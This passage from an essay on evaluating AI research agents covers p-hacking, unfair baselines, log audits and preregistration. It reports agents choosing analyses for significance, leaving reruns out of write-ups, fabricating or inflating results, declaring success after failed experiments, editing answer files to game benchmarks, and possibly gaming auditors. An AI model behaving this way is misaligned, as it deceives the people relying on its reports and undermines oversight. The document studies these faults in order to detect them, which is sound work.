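Choosing early doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. The early agent could have learned from published papers that a baseline was weak, picked it, and beaten it without luck. "Before seeing results" is also hard to define for a language model, because the model may have learned other people's results from its training data.

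The late agent's procedure is less reliable. If each agent works on 100 methods that are no better than their rivals, the early agent will produce about 5 tables with a false lead and the late agent about 23. If an evaluator repeats the original comparison many times and finds that the lead is real, the evidence about that method is the same for both agents, but the evaluator still has less reason to trust the late agent's next table.

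Reliability and honesty are different, though. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes the typical p-hacker as an opportunist who wants a particular finding. The agent that chose its comparison late might be one, or it might sincerely think that the comparison it won was the most informative. The agent that chose early may have done so only because it always takes the first baseline on the list. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the method works can rerun the comparison and ignore the agent's reasons for choosing it, but someone who plans to let the agent work unsupervised can't ignore them.

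In practice, most agents probably resemble the late one. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna the minimum-wage data, it ran some analysis before writing its first script in 97.9% of reruns. In about a quarter of reruns, it edited the script containing its final analysis after starting the report. The prompt encouraged exploration, so agents with stricter instructions might behave differently.

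### Three cases and their remedies

On the minimum-wage data, Luna showed both a default and a pull towards significant results. The data come from a survey of 410 fast-food restaurants, and the researchers reran Luna about 3,000 times on random sets of 150. Luna favoured a measure of employment that left out managers, and used it in 39% of the reruns where another measure would have given a more significant result, which looks like a default. But Luna was also at least twice as likely to choose each measure the researchers examined when that measure gave the most significant result. The same was true of the decision whether to adjust for differences between restaurant chains.

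Telling this agent to use sound methods would achieve little, since AI reviewers judged 99.5% of its analyses to be sound. Hiding the results until it has chosen an analysis would remove the pull of the results, and so would testing the chosen analysis on new data. Neither would stop it from using a default measure, but that may be harmless if the measure is sensible. The easiest remedy might be to change the request, because the researchers asked for the most statistically compelling finding and the agent may simply have done what they asked.

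Claude Sonnet 5.5, which showed no such tendency, wrote that picking the smallest p-value from "about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". Its stated reason, unlike Luna's, matched its behaviour. An agent can evidently see many results without letting them determine its choice.

Poor judgement is the most natural explanation for the alarm project, in which the agent concluded from a few failed signals that no signal could work. A bias toward attractive results would have led it to the opposite conclusion. Claude Fable 5 made a similar mistake when Kirgis and colleagues asked it to improve the agent's set-up after the trial runs. It made broad changes based on a single example, although it had no result of its own to protect.

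Still, the agent in the alarm project may have had a different incentive, to produce a paper it could finish. The brief required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this may have encouraged the negative result. When a test on a second model seemed to overturn the agent's conclusion, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The check was justified, but nobody knows whether the agent would have looked as hard if the test had agreed with it. An evaluator could find out by planting the same error in a result that supports the agent's conclusion.

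That study's collaborators also disagree about the cause. Their proposed explanations include a lack of creativity and fixation on an early belief. The remedy depends on the cause. An agent that misjudges small tests needs to work out how large an effect its test could detect before it drops an idea. That won't help an agent that is just trying to finish, but allowing it to submit "no result" might.

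The reruns in InnovationEval come closest to knowing deception. Both agents knew what the reruns would do to their scores, so they already understood why the reruns were misleading. The case against Sol is stronger because its write-up didn't mention the reruns at all, but Sol could have lost track of them by the time it wrote the paper. Either way, the evaluator has to take the number of runs from the log rather than the write-up.

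### Declaring success after failed experiments

Sometimes an agent declares success whatever happened, even without a favourable comparison. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* lists this among six recurring failures. In one example, the agent said its experiments had successfully validated the hypothesis, although they had produced an average error of exactly zero or used a placeholder instead of the real reward signal. The people running the project later did a round of editing to tone down the paper's claims.

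An error of exactly zero almost always means that something is broken. Deception seems unlikely here, because an agent trying to deceive people would do better to report a small, believable error. The researchers suspect that training rewards models more for being agreeable and helpful than for being sceptical. If so, the agent was biased toward good news and may never have considered whether an error of zero was possible. A rule that flags impossible values would catch this example, but it would miss a result that is possible but suspiciously good.

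These were 2025 models, but the problem hasn't gone away. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes models that play down problems and say they have finished when they clearly haven't. It says they often seem to "try" to make sloppy work look good, and the quotation marks leave open how deliberate this is. The essay reports one person's experience and doesn't measure how often models behave this way.

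According to the essay, the problems occur mostly on harder or larger tasks. This could be poor judgement, since models make more mistakes on hard tasks and may fail to notice them. But hard tasks are also often hard to check, so training may have rewarded work that only looked finished. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator could give an agent equally hard tasks and tell it which half will be checked. False claims of success are probably mistakes if the agent claims success equally often in both halves, but probably deliberate if it does so mainly in the unchecked half.

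## Detecting unfair comparisons from papers, code and logs

An agent's finished paper usually shows little evidence of an unfair comparison. Most of the evidence is in the code and the run log.

An auditor can be a person or another language model. The table sets out an audit in five steps, with rough estimates of the cost.

| Step | What the auditor needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| List the options the agent had | The task, the agent's plan and searches, knowledge of the field | Minutes for a model, perhaps an hour for a specialist |
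| Count the settings tried for each method | Code and a record of every run | Minutes, if a script can read the log |
| Find runs missing from the paper | Paper, run log and output files | Minutes for a model, hours for a person |
| Date each change of metric or data | Timestamps or saved versions of the code | Minutes for a model, hours for a person |
| Repeat the key comparison with a matched baseline | Working code, data and graphics processors | Tens to thousands of dollars |

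Suppose an agent reports that its new classifier beats a baseline by 4 points on average across two datasets. The auditor first looks for other datasets and baselines the agent could have used. The agent's plan names four datasets, and the agent cites a newer baseline from its literature search but never tests it. A model can collect these alternatives from the log, but it may take a specialist to notice one that the agent never came across.

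The auditor then counts the settings tried and finds 20 for the new method and 2 for the baseline. If scores across settings have a standard deviation of one point, unequal tuning alone would produce a lead of about 1.3 points. The count should include abandoned versions, and it has to draw on the code because a single logged command can run a loop over many settings.

To find missing runs, the auditor matches the log and the paper in both directions. The log shows that the agent also ran the other two datasets, where its method led by 0.5 points on one and trailed by 1 on the other. The average lead over all four datasets is 1.9 points, not the 4 points reported for two. The auditor also looks in the log for the run behind each number in the paper, which exposes invented results.

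A script can do part of this matching. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested a script that traces every number in a report to its source. It flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their results file or log, but none of the 25 whose results file and log contained the same wrong result. A model auditor flagged 23 of those 25. It makes sense to run the script first, since it takes little compute and raised no false alarms in this test, and then have a model or a person judge whether the results are plausible.

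The timing of a change shows whether the agent could have been reacting to a result. If it switched from accuracy to F1 an hour after its first full results, the auditor should compare the methods on both metrics. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a similar audit for an agent that helps people test product changes on users. In some sessions, the agent had suggested removing days with unfavourable readings. The audit therefore checks for exclusions added after the results were available, and for searches across metrics or time windows.

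Saved versions of the project also let researchers undo a fault. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) used an audit agent to find the round in which their research agent had downloaded test data. They then reran the project from the version saved before that round, with tighter restrictions.

#### The cost and meaning of a rerun

In the example, a matched comparison requires 18 more settings for the baseline on each of four datasets, then five fresh runs of each method on each dataset. At $2 an hour for an H100 graphics processor, the price used in *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), these 112 runs cost $112 in total if each takes half an hour, and almost $11,000 if each takes two days. The auditor can save money by repeating only the cheapest experiment that would support the main claim. Salunkhe and colleagues chose targets this way for their benchmark on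 reproducing published papers, and kept each one within 96 H100-hours, or $192.

Reading is much cheaper than rerunning experiments. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models audited 50 complex benchmark tasks for under $15 in total, although the log of a six-day research project would cost more to read. So it makes sense to do the reading steps on every paper and keep reruns for important or suspicious claims.

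A failed rerun doesn't prove that the original result was wrong. The best agent tested by Salunkhe and colleagues reproduced only 41% of the results that had released code, data and trained models. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026), an agent checked 133 tables and figures from 36 papers. It judged that 68 of the 85 unsuccessful checks required nothing from the papers' authors. A check can fail because the data is private, for instance, or because the full experiment takes too long. Three of the 48 successful checks still led to a request for clarification or repair.

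Existing audits cover different parts of this procedure. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) applied four checks to 75 papers from five research systems. It reran the submitted solution to verify its score, looked for violations of the task rules, looked up the references, and compared the described method with the code. For one system, only 42% of papers passed the score check. None of the four checks examines the baseline, so an agent could leave it untuned and still pass them all. The checklist in *ARIS* (2026) comes closer to the faults discussed here, since it covers reporting only the best seed and making claims broader than the experiments support.

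### How much logs and code help

Luo and colleagues measured what an auditor gains from seeing more than the paper. They used projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 to assemble 200 examples for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the fault was present using a list of questions for each fault, such as whether the system had ignored harder benchmarks without justification.

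The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code.

| Fault | Found, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Found, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data used in development | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
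| Results selected afterwards | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The extra material more than doubled the detection rate for selected results and left the false alarm rate almost unchanged. The higher detection rate makes sense because an experiment that the agent left out of the paper may appear only in the log. Benchmark choice still produced many false alarms, perhaps because it is partly a matter of judgement whether a benchmark is appropriate.

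The two systems rarely or never misused metrics or test data on their own, so the researchers planted these faults by hand. For example, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and edited the logs to match. They don't mention changing the paper. If they didn't, nobody could have found the leak from the paper alone, and the poor result in the paper-only condition was inevitable. Real leaks are often subtler. However, the planted faults weren't consistently easier to find, since the detection rates for the two faults that weren't planted were 87% and 67%.

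Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from their research agent's report and altered half of them to inflate the results. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, did far better on this test when it had the agent's records, finding the altered claims with an F1 of 0.965. With only the report, its F1 was 0.268, so it must have missed most of the alterations. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67. But each altered claim contradicted something in the records, and finding such a contradiction is easier than checking whether a baseline had a fair chance.

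How the records are organised also matters. The same auditor did worse on the logs of two other research systems. In one case, the report left out a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. Queen and colleagues built the system with the best-organised records, so they had an interest in this result, but the explanation is plausible. An auditor can't easily count settings or work out when changes were made if each experiment has its own file format and some overwrite earlier results.

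### What a flag is worth

In Luo and colleagues' test, half of the examples had the fault. Suppose instead that one paper in five has it, and that an evaluator runs the classifier on 100 papers with their logs and code. It flags about 16 of the 20 faulty papers and 24 of the 80 sound ones. The share of flagged papers that really have the fault is

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.78}{0.20 \times 0.78 + 0.80 \times 0.30} \approx 0.39$$

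or about 40%. Among the 60 papers without a flag, about 4 have the fault, or 7%. The classifier is therefore useful for deciding which papers to read first, but a flag on its own is a poor reason to reject a paper. With the paper alone, a flag would raise the probability of a fault only from 20% to 21%.

Checking a paper for more faults raises the chance of at least one false alarm. If false alarms occurred independently at the four rates in the table, an evaluator who rejected every paper with at least one flag would reject about 77% of the papers with none of the faults.

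Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, however. In two of his studies, Dong read every flag on supposedly clean items and found that the model auditor had sometimes flagged defects he had introduced by mistake. The same could be true of some of the 30%, which would make the classifier more accurate than it appears.

Reading a paper several times and accepting any single flag catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. In Dong's tests on ordinary code, one reading caught 10.7% of the defective programs. Eight readings caught 30.0% but also flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. Requiring two readings to agree reduces false alarms but misses more faults. At Luo and colleagues' rates, and if errors were independent, 63% of the papers flagged twice would have the fault, but the auditor would find only 61% of the faulty papers. Two readings by the same model probably share many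 errors, so the real reduction in false alarms would be smaller.

A person can check the flags instead. In *RSI-Master* (2026), a model audits the experiments and human experts recheck every violation it reports. At an hour per paper, checking the 40 flagged papers in the example would take a working week and confirm about 16 faults.

People may also need a model's help to find faults. Queen and colleagues planted errors in an agent's paper and gave eight reviewers an hour each. The four who had only the paper and code found an average of 0.25 planted errors, while the four who also had the saved records and an audit agent found 3.5. The groups were tiny, and the study can't separate the effect of the records from that of the agent that searched them. But an hour was evidently too short for reviewers to read a large codebase unaided.

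### The 117 papers in ResearchArena

In the ResearchArena set-up, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code write 117 papers. An automatic reviewer scored each paper from 0 to 10 on the text alone. The three agents then reviewed every paper with read-only access to the code, logs and results. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files by hand.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
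|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, paper only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper doesn't match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few experiments for the claim | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments don't match the plan or paper | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Claude Code's papers scored about as well as the average human submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference (5.42), when judged on the text alone. All three agents' scores fell when the files were also available, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the papers was good enough for a top conference.

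The drop in scores is weak evidence that access to the files caused it, because the reviewers also changed. Codex gave an average score of 2.89, Claude Code 3.95 and Kimi Code 5.69. Kimi Code, with full access to the files, gave Claude Code's papers 6.2, higher than the paper-only score. A different panel could have produced a larger drop or none. Luo and colleagues used the same model in both conditions, so their comparison avoids this problem.

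As reviewers, Claude Code and Codex also disagreed about which papers were better, each rating its own above the other's. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences to how strict each reviewer was in general, not to favouritism. Codex may also have had good reason to prefer its own papers, which matched their files much more often than Claude Code's did.

Mismatches between papers and their files are stronger evidence that the files need checking. One Kimi Code paper reported results that the agent had produced by adding random variation to numbers written into its code. In a paper on compilers, Claude Code claimed to have used 87 benchmark programs, but the files supported only 20.

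Even with access to the files, the reviewers didn't always act on such a mismatch. They were instructed to compare every number with the results and reject papers that didn't match. The compiler paper still got an average of 5.33, one of Claude Code's better scores. Reviewers could give only even numbers, so at least one of the three must have given it 6 or more, which meant revision rather than rejection. That reviewer either missed the mismatch or didn't think it was serious.

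A flag is also weaker evidence of a fault when an agent's papers rarely have that fault. If the log-reading classifier detected mismatches as well as it detected its own four faults, only 12% of the Codex papers it flagged would have a mismatch, compared with 90% of the Kimi Code papers it flagged. Before deciding how to treat the flags, an evaluator should therefore check a random sample of the agent's papers by hand to estimate how often they have the fault.

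### What an audit can miss

Logs can be incomplete. A sub-agent's work may never reach the main log, and an agent can overwrite the output of an earlier run. The auditor can look for gaps by comparing the log with records that the agent doesn't control. If the provider billed 60 GPU-hours and the logged runs add up to 35, the auditor should find out what happened in the other 25.

Other choices leave no trace because the agent never wrote them down. An agent that always uses the same familiar dataset may not mention any alternative, and one that drops an analysis after a bad result may give no reason. The replays that Gunsilius and colleagues use don't rely on the log, but in some of their experiments, choosing an analysis took the agent up to 157,000 times as long as running it. The method also assumes that the agent describes its final analysis accurately.

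Some faults are visible only to someone who knows the field. A ResearchArena paper on data cleaning overlapped heavily with an existing method called ShapleyPipe but neither cited it nor compared against it. A paper can have this fault even if every number in it matches the files. This paper also received an average score of 5.33 from reviewers who had instructions to search for earlier work.

Auditors also struggle when nobody has defined what counts as a fault. In Dong's tests on ordinary code, the first three groups of auditors missed 57 defective programs on every reading. Two language models later judged that in 44 of these, the specification didn't make clear what the program should do. An open-ended research task leaves more undefined than a programming exercise, including how much tuning a baseline should get. An auditor can report that the agent tried 20 settings for one method and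 2 for the other, but may have no rule for deciding whether this is acceptable.

Agents could also learn what auditors check. An agent that expects an auditor to count the hyperparameter settings tried for each method could try 20 for the baseline, all with bad learning rates. The count would look fair, so the auditor would also have to examine the range of settings. An agent could learn to do this without any plan to deceive, if a developer trains it to pass audits.

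An agent can also influence an auditor through its own explanations. Dong and colleagues repeated some of their conference audits with the authors' checklists left blank, and found that the checklist answers affected which code the auditing agent inspected and whether it asked for corrections. This helps when the answers are honest, but Dong and colleagues also cite a test of another checking tool in which rewritten explanations led to more favourable evaluations of unchanged papers. Luo and colleagues suggest that research agents might manipulate AI reviewers, as some people already do by hiding messages in their papers, but the study didn't test for this.

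An evaluator can make the checks harder to game by keeping some of them secret and out of training. The matched rerun is probably the hardest step to game, because the auditor tunes the baseline and runs the test. The rerun can still give a flattering result if the agent picked favourable data, unless the auditor also adds datasets that the agent didn't choose.

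## Whether evaluators should fix the choices in advance

Evaluators could avoid much of this auditing by choosing the metric, the data and the baseline themselves before the agent starts. Benchmarks differ a lot in how many of these choices they leave to the agent.

### From a set target to an open question

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) fixes nearly everything in advance. Each of its 20 tasks, drawn from 17 machine learning papers, specifies a problem, a dataset and a metric. In one task, the agent predicts the similarity of sentence pairs from the SICK dataset and is scored on the rank correlation between its predictions and the correct ratings. It gets no starting code, so it must work out how to build and train a model, but it can't choose how it is scored. Agents beat the best published human result on 4 tasks and fell short on 16. The models included GPT-4o and o3-mini,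 so these results are weak evidence about current agents.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) also gives the agent its baselines. It takes five papers that major conferences singled out in 2025, keeps their datasets, scoring code and baselines, and removes the method each paper proposed. The agent has to invent a replacement. An agent running GPT-5 beat the supplied baselines in 1 of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. In that one run, it also beat the human method that had been removed.

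Newer models would probably do better. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) built 48 computer science tasks in a similar way, by deleting a paper's contribution from its released code, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of its runs. The tasks are different, but the passing standard was higher, because the agent had to match the deleted code, not just the older baselines.

FrontierML, which the startup Synthetic Sciences presented in November 2026, leaves more of these choices to the agent. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), each agent gets one of 25 machine learning problems, 12 hours, H100 graphics processors and access to papers and datasets. It has to develop its own measures of progress and decide how far to trust them. The evaluators then test the finished model or method in a way the agent couldn't see while working. Claude Fable 5.2 did best of five models, with an average normalised score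 of 0.523, and no model reached the level set for high performance on any problem. According to YesPress' *Synthetic Sciences wants to hand every researcher an AI co-scientist* (2026), the startup builds AI research agents itself, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But it has released 15 of the problems with full records of the agents' work, so outsiders can check part of the result.

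The shadow evaluations, with their expert reviewers, fix almost nothing beyond the question and the resources.

| Design | Fixed by the evaluator | Left to the agent | Final judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRS-Bench | Problem, dataset, metric, score to match | Model and training method | Score on test labels |
| ResearchGym | The same, plus working baselines | A new method | The original paper's scoring code |
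| FrontierML | Problem and final test | Method, development data, measures of progress | Hidden evaluation |
| Shadow evaluations | Question and resources | Nearly everything else | Review by specialists |

### The case for fixing the choices

When every agent faces the same metric, data and baseline, a difference in scores must come from the agents or from luck. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared six research agents this way on 18 tasks, with all six running on GPT-5.4. One agent, which keeps any code change that improves the validation score, averaged 0.192 on the benchmark's scale, and the more elaborate AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.193. If each agent had picked its own metric, nobody could have learned from the scores that the simple strategy was about as good.

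A fixed score also lets evaluators compare agents directly with people. For *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 71 eight-hour attempts by human experts at seven research engineering tasks. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) takes its tasks from machine learning competitions because their public leaderboards already contain human results.

However, a common final test is enough for this kind of comparison. A different benchmark also called FrontierML, published in October by Induction Labs, gives agents a few validation examples and $10 to $200 for computing and data. With so few examples, the agents have to find other ways to measure their progress, but they are all scored on the same large hidden test. Opus 5.5 scored 45.4 with $10 and 58.8 with $200, according to EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026). A human researcher scored 56 and 66.1 with the same budgets,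 according to Clark's *Import AI 481* (2026). Comparability is therefore a good reason to fix the final test, but a weak reason to fix everything the agent does before it.

The argument about baselines is stronger. If the evaluator supplies a well-tuned rival, as in InnovationEval, the agent can't win by neglecting it. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* shows how much care this takes. The company ran 153 attempts by 18 models to train a small language model to a set loss in as few steps as possible. The public leaderboard had accepted the tuned baseline at 3,250 steps, but under its own verification rules, Prime Intellect found that the baseline needed 3,290. The best human claim was 2,600 steps, so Claude Fable 5, with 2,726, had closed

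$$\frac{3290 - 2726}{3290 - 2600} \approx 81.7\%$$

of the gap. With the leaderboard's baseline, the share would be 80.6%, which is hardly different. But for GPT-5.5, which needed 3,234 steps, the share drops from 8.1% to 2.5%. Assuming the agents' results had to pass the same verification, 3,290 is the right starting point. An evaluator who had copied the leaderboard's number would have taken away most of the credit due to the weakest agents. The human figure of 2,600 was still awaiting acceptance, so the other end of the gap is less certain.

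Fixed metrics also reduce the work of grading. A whole ResearchGym run costs the agent's operator about $10 to $20, and a script can score the submission, whereas a specialist might need a day to assess an open-ended paper. Evaluators could instead use a language model to grade open-ended work, as Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) did for 201 research tasks in *MLR-Bench*. But Garikaparthi and colleagues object that agents can get high scores from such judges with superficial novelty, and that the scores correlate poorly with how well the ideas work when implemented.

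Specialists still have to design the tasks, though. Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 papers, used a language model to cut the list to 90, and selected five by hand. They also put each withheld method back to confirm that it reproduced the published scores. Lupidi and colleagues built about 100 tasks and kept 20. This takes less work than expert review if many agents take the test. The saving shrinks if models soon solve all the tasks, which *FrontierPhysics* (2026) describes as common among closed-ended science benchmarks.

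### The case against

The main objection to fixing the choices in advance is that choosing good evidence is part of research. Synthetic Sciences gives this as its reason for making agents develop their own measures of progress. If the evaluator makes these choices, a high score can't show that the agent would have made them well.

Evidence from biology suggests that agents can be worse at making such choices than at other parts of research. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) turned 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics into tasks in which the agent sees the records available at the time and must commit to the next experimental step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

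A fixed metric and dataset may work like one of those hints. An agent told to measure accuracy on real shifts in the data could do it well even if it would have chosen artificial shifts on its own. The evaluator would then overestimate how well the agent works alone.

LabBench doesn't settle how large this effect is in machine learning. Reilly and colleagues based their 20 to 22 criteria per task on what the laboratory had decided, so an agent could lose points for a different but equally good experiment. Wet-lab experiments are also slower and more expensive than most machine learning experiments, which makes each choice matter more. Fixed tasks are still useful because skill at improving a given score is worth measuring separately, particularly if people will continue to choose the questions and metrics. But nobody should present that score as a measure of research ability in general.

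Agents can also game a fixed metric. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026) cites evidence from RE-Bench that some agents changed the files with the correct answers or manipulated numerical precision instead of solving the problem. An obvious remedy is to keep the scoring code and final test data out of the agent's reach. In *FrontierCS 2*, the agent can submit code at any time and get a score on a development test, but the evaluator, the final test and the human reference stay private. In ResearchGym, the agent can run the grader itself, so it could in principle keep adjusting its method to improve the same scores that the evaluator will report. A second agent later checks the logs and file changes for tampering, but an agent can overfit through repeated grading without tampering with anything.

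An agent can also game an open-ended task, where it has no score to raise, by writing in whatever way pleases its reviewer. But a fixed metric gives many agents the same target for a long time, so developers may end up training on it, perhaps unintentionally.

The designer's choices may also be poor. ResearchGym reports each agent's score divided by the withheld method's score. Suppose a baseline scores 70 and the withheld method 75. An agent that submits the baseline unchanged gets 70/75, or 93%, although it has improved nothing. Garikaparthi and colleagues also report whether the agent beat the baselines, which prevents the worst misreading, but someone who saw only the ratio might think the agent had nearly matched human researchers.

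A subtler problem with FML-bench is that Zou and colleagues count any result below the baseline as zero, so bad luck can't cancel out good luck. If a method is exactly as good as the baseline and test scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, its average recorded improvement will be about 0.4 points. This exaggerates the agents' progress, but it hardly affects comparisons between them if they all benefit equally.

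Mistakes like these are at least public, and one correction repairs the comparison for every agent. If 20 agents each choose a different metric, an evaluator has to find 20 different mistakes. But a mistake in a benchmark distorts every result in the same direction, and averaging over more agents won't reduce the distortion. Designers can limit this risk by also reporting results under a second reasonable metric or baseline.

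### Committing to a plan before the results

An evaluator can also leave the choices to the agent but require it to commit to them before it sees the results. Human researchers call this preregistration. They file a dated plan that states their hypothesis, outcome measures, exclusion rules and analysis before they collect the data.

A plan fixed in advance can settle nearly every choice. One task in *ARC Bench*, a collection of research tasks, compares three methods for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. The hypothesis is that one of them, CMA-ES, will reach a lower average value than both rivals on at least two of three functions, over ten or more random starts, with the same evaluation budget for each method. An agent committed to this hypothesis couldn't switch metrics or give a rival too little tuning without breaking its plan.

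It could still pass too easily. If the three methods were equally good, each would have a one in three chance of doing best on any function, and CMA-ES would win at least two functions with probability

$$3 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3 = \tfrac{7}{27} \approx 26\%$$

Requiring a win on all three would cut this to 4%. So before accepting a plan, the evaluator should work out how often a useless method would satisfy it.

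A more basic problem is that preregistration relies on the data not existing yet. Nobody can look at the outcomes of a clinical trial before the patients have taken the drug, but an agent doing machine learning research can run an experiment, register it and then run it again. If the agent tries many analyses, registers one that came out significant by luck and reruns it on the same data, it will get the same result and appear to have confirmed a prediction. Repeating the analysis on fresh data would usually show that the result was luck.

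Evaluators have an advantage over journals, which deal with human researchers, because they control the computer the agent works on. They can release part of the data for a pilot, take the agent's plan, and only then release the rest. This doesn't work with a public dataset that the agent can download or remembers from training. It also works badly if the plan is due too early. The agents in the shadow evaluations settled on their ideas within hours, and a binding plan at that point would have committed them to the five hand-picked traits. Evaluators would do better to take the plan after a pilot, allow later changes, and require results under both the original and revised plans.

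The cost of large experiments also provides some protection. OpenRSI, which is building a benchmark of large model-development projects, lists a sample pre-training task that takes 18,432 H100-hours per run, or about $37,000 at $2 an hour. An agent can't secretly run that experiment 20 times and register the best version. It can run many small experiments first, but the large run then tests whether their results hold.

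### Preregistering for the next model

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Maria Thomas, Kristina Gligorić and Nihar Shah propose a way to restore the missing protection when an experiment uses a language model to produce or label data. The researcher refines the procedure on existing models, then registers it with a list of eligible future models. The researcher then runs the registered procedure on the first eligible model released afterwards, and that result is the one that counts. The researcher can't have tuned the prompt to that model, because it didn't exist at the time of registration.

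The registration has to include the exact prompts and settings, what counts as a valid answer, and when to abandon a model that gives too many invalid ones. The rule for which models are eligible must be precise enough for an outsider to apply. Otherwise the researcher could find a reason to reject the first new model and wait for one with more favorable results.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two consecutive days, which should be about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on models from four companies. A combination counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. When a combination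 succeeded on one model, it failed on the next in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diets.

The diet figure doesn't show that deliberate manipulation usually fails to transfer. With 100 pairs of days, a model that flipped a coin for each pair would reach the 53% threshold about 31% of the time, and a second such model would then miss it 69% of the time. Much of the apparent protection could therefore come from lucky results failing to repeat, though a repeat experiment should reveal those too. The researchers chose the low threshold to detect small shifts, and also tried others. The review result is better evidence that manipulation usually fails to transfer, because a good classifier would label almost none of those reviews as AI-written.

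They also followed their own advice and preregistered a test. Seven combinations had succeeded on the previous model, and six failed on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model to appear. With only seven cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 42% to nearly 100%. In the earlier data, the protocol still stopped at least 60% of hacks when an opportunist picked the most promising combination to register, and at least half when all the eligible models came from one company.

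So the protocol stops many false findings but lets a substantial minority through. A failure on the new model is also ambiguous, because some real effects occur in one model and not in another. This ambiguity matters most if the claim is about a particular model. If an agent claims that a prompting technique helps language models in general, a failure on the new model is a fair objection.

An agent with a six-day deadline can't wait for a new model, but an evaluator could hold back an existing one and run the registered procedure on it. The protection would then depend on the agent having no access to that model, which is easier to arrange if the model is obscure or unreleased than if it is popular. When the experiment compares training methods on a table of data, a new language model doesn't help, so the evaluator needs a dataset that the agent hasn't seen.

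### Budgets, required baselines and open records

Evaluators can constrain the agent without fixing a full plan. They can set equal tuning budgets and name one or two baselines that every paper must include, while letting the agent add others. This prevents the most common unfair comparisons and still lets the agent choose the metric and data that the question needs.

A fixed budget should apply to the baseline as well as the agents. In FML-bench, Zou and colleagues give each agent 100 experiments, which makes the agents comparable with each other. But they measure improvement over an untouched baseline, so an agent could gain just by using its experiments to tune the baseline's settings. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the agent had invented anything. The evaluator could also run a simple automatic search over the baseline's settings for 100 experiments and report its score.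 Only gains beyond that score would suggest a better method.

Required baselines can also go out of date, and an agent may treat them as sufficient even if its literature search finds a stronger one. The required baselines should therefore be a minimum, and the agent should still be responsible for looking for stronger ones.

Evaluators can leave all the choices to the agent and make them visible by disclosing every run. Prime Intellect published its agents' working notes and a ledger of individual runs along with its results, so readers can see how many attempts lie behind each record. However, future models may train on good solutions in the published material, which would make the benchmark tasks partly a test of memory. *FrontierCS 2* keeps more than 100 further tasks private. A reasonable compromise is to publish some tasks with the records of every run and use the others for scoring,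 which is close to what Synthetic Sciences has done.

Publishing the records also doesn't ensure that anyone reads them. A reader of the abstract may see only the best result, unless the evaluator requires the number of attempts to appear next to it.

### A check that can block a claim

A stricter approach is to let the agent work freely but not let it report its main claim until the claim passes a test the agent doesn't control. The agent submits the method, the baseline and a statement such as "our method is at least 2 points more accurate". The evaluator then runs the method and the baseline on hidden data. If the method doesn't achieve the claimed lead, the agent can still describe it, but only as unconfirmed.

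FML-bench already does most of what this would require. The agent sees only validation scores, and at the end the software picks the version with the best validation score and runs it once on the hidden test. Zou and colleagues use the result as a score, but an evaluator could also use it to decide which claims the paper may make. Such a check would have stopped Fable 5 from claiming the improvement that Owen and Bye didn't find.

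Suppose agents submit 100 methods, 20 of which work, and the check passes 80% of the working methods and 5% of the useless ones. Then 16 working and 4 useless methods pass, so 80% of the published claims are true. If the agents could claim success for everything, only 20% would be true. The check also leaves 4 working methods unconfirmed.

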